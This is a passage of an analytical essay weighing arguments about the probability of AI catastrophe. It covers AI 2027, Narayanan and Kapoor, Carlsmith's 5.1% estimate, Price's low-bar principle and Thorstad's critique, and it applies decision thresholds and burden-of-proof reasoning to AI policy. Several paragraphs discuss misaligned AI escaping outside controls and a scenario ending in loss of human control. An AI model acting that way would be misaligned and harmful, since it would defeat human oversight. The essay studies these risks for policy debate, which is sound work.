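Preferring one story isn't enough to establish how likely a catastrophe is. *AI 2027*, for example, has an ending in which humanity survives. If someone gives its account of fast progress a 60% chance, and disaster a 50% chance in that case, the chance of both is 30%. The evidence about research speed bears mainly on the 60%.

The second number depends on control. In their joint statement, the two teams agree that alignment is unsolved and that people shouldn't give AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls outside the AI will work, and say the task isn't even "particularly hard". The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Slow adoption by businesses wouldn't settle this because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their reply to Thompson, an attacker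 can use AI to do harm before organizations adopt it.

Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes a story that neither team tells, in which catastrophe builds up gradually as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military. She compares it to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly become fragile until one shock brings down many of them. This future would look like the one in *AI as Normal Technology* for a long time and still end in catastrophe. A jury that heard only the two original stories would not consider it.

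### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Unlike a court, which has to pick a winner, a forecaster can divide the probability among several stories and revise the figures later. A verdict also can't change the past events it concerns, but a warning about AI may lead people to prevent the catastrophe it predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own view as being as much a prescription as a prediction.

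The larger difference is in how much worse one mistake is than the other. A 50% threshold suits civil courts because they treat the two possible mistakes as about equally bad. At Carlsmith's 5.1%, a precaution that would prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile if failing to take it when needed is more than about 19 times as bad as taking it needlessly (0.949 / 0.051). Few people would put the ratio that low when one of the mistakes leads to the end of human control. So an argument can fail under every legal rule in this section and still justify action.

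The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more damage something could do, the lower the bar should be for taking the risk seriously. Emergency rooms set a low bar, treating many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack so as not to miss the few who are. Criminal courts set a high one, accepting that some guilty people will go free so as not to convict the innocent. Price was criticizing a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that *Nature* couldn't have been confident enough to dismiss the doomsday, not that it is likely.

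To suggest where the bar should be, Price looks at the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management claimed to aim for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, he proposes the much safer standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit.

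Carlsmith's 5.1% is about 500,000 times Price's limit, and the superforecasters' 0.2% is 20,000 times the limit. The comparison is loose because a flight lasts a few hours and these forecasts cover decades. But if we spread the superforecasters' 0.2% evenly over 500 releases of new AI systems, each release would carry a risk of one in 250,000, which is still 40 times the limit.

Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises in return an astronomical reward that you can't quite rule out. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This is fair as long as the experts have good reasons for those probabilities.

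### Thorstad's objection to nontrivial probabilities

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to people who offer a probability in place of evidence. His main target is longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a top priority, which he says rests partly on the claim that AI poses a significant near-term risk. When critics say that there is too little evidence for such a claim, its defenders sometimes reply that even a 1% chance is enough because the stakes are so high. Thorstad calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit".

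One problem is that anyone can invent a catastrophe. Pascal argued that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics answered that a different god might punish believers. Thorstad adds a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. Giving this future a 1% probability would be absurd, because we could invent thousands of equally bad futures and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Thorstad concludes that a strong claim about the future starts with a tiny probability and needs evidence to raise it.

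The gambit also gets weaker each time someone uses it. If a person answers four separate doubts by saying that each claim still has a 1% chance, given the ones before, then by the product rule all four together have a chance of one in 100 million. If people use the gambit often enough, the expected loss can become negligible even when the stakes are enormous.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticizes, replied in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration. He had been explaining why calling a claim "inconclusive", as Thorstad had done in an earlier paper, isn't enough to dismiss it. He also thinks futures like Carol's are much less believable than the claims Thorstad was attacking. Yetter-Chappell is right that a claim can be far from proven and still likely enough to matter, but this doesn't determine whether any particular risk deserves a probability of 1%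 or one in a billion.

A multi-step argument is one way to supply what Thorstad asks for. Carlsmith gives reasons for each of his six figures, so a reader can examine and challenge the basis for the 5.1%. Suppose Thorstad's doubts about steps 3 and 4 lead someone to divide both figures by ten, to 4% and 6.5%. The total falls to 0.05%. Precautions would then be worthwhile only if the loss were at least about 2,000 times their cost. Cheap precautions, such as paying for more research, could still meet that threshold, but many expensive ones would not.

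These calculations assume that the precaution would certainly work. If a policy has a 10% chance of succeeding, and success would cut Carlsmith's 5.1% risk by a fifth, the expected reduction in risk is only about 0.1 percentage points. This expected reduction is the figure to compare with the policy's cost. If the policy might also increase the risk, the figure is smaller and could be negative.

### Who bears the burden of proof

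In a civil trial, the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. No rule assigns that burden in arguments about AI, and each side tends to place it on the other.

Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside. They need an extremely strong case because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do so much harm. Vredenburgh notes that listing survival stories has a similar effect, because people who feel confident about the future then have to say what will save us.

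Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson, put a heavy burden on anyone who proposes "extraordinary" government intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts companies instead of the people who would misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. As a warning, they recall that the US government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

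They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not the attack comes from AI. Resilience is a good answer to many kinds of misuse, but nobody could recover from the racing ending of *AI 2027*, so the response to that danger depends entirely on how likely it is.

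Price wants a low bar for taking a risk seriously, while Kapoor and Narayanan want a high bar for restricting what people may build. These are different decisions, so they disagree less than they seem to. Similarly, the law lets police search a house on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict the owner. A 5% risk could easily be enough to require companies to report safety problems without being enough for a ban. Both the *AI 2027* team and Kapoor and Narayanan support such a reporting requirement.

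People who agree on a risk threshold can still disagree about what to apply it to. Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that we should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. What the principle rules out depends on how many decisions we consider at once. Suppose the threshold is a 1% risk of catastrophe, and companies plan 100 releases with an independent risk of 0.05% each. Each release is far below the threshold, but the combined risk is 4.9%. A regulator who judges the releases one at a time will approve all 100, even though the same threshold would lead them to reject the series as a whole.
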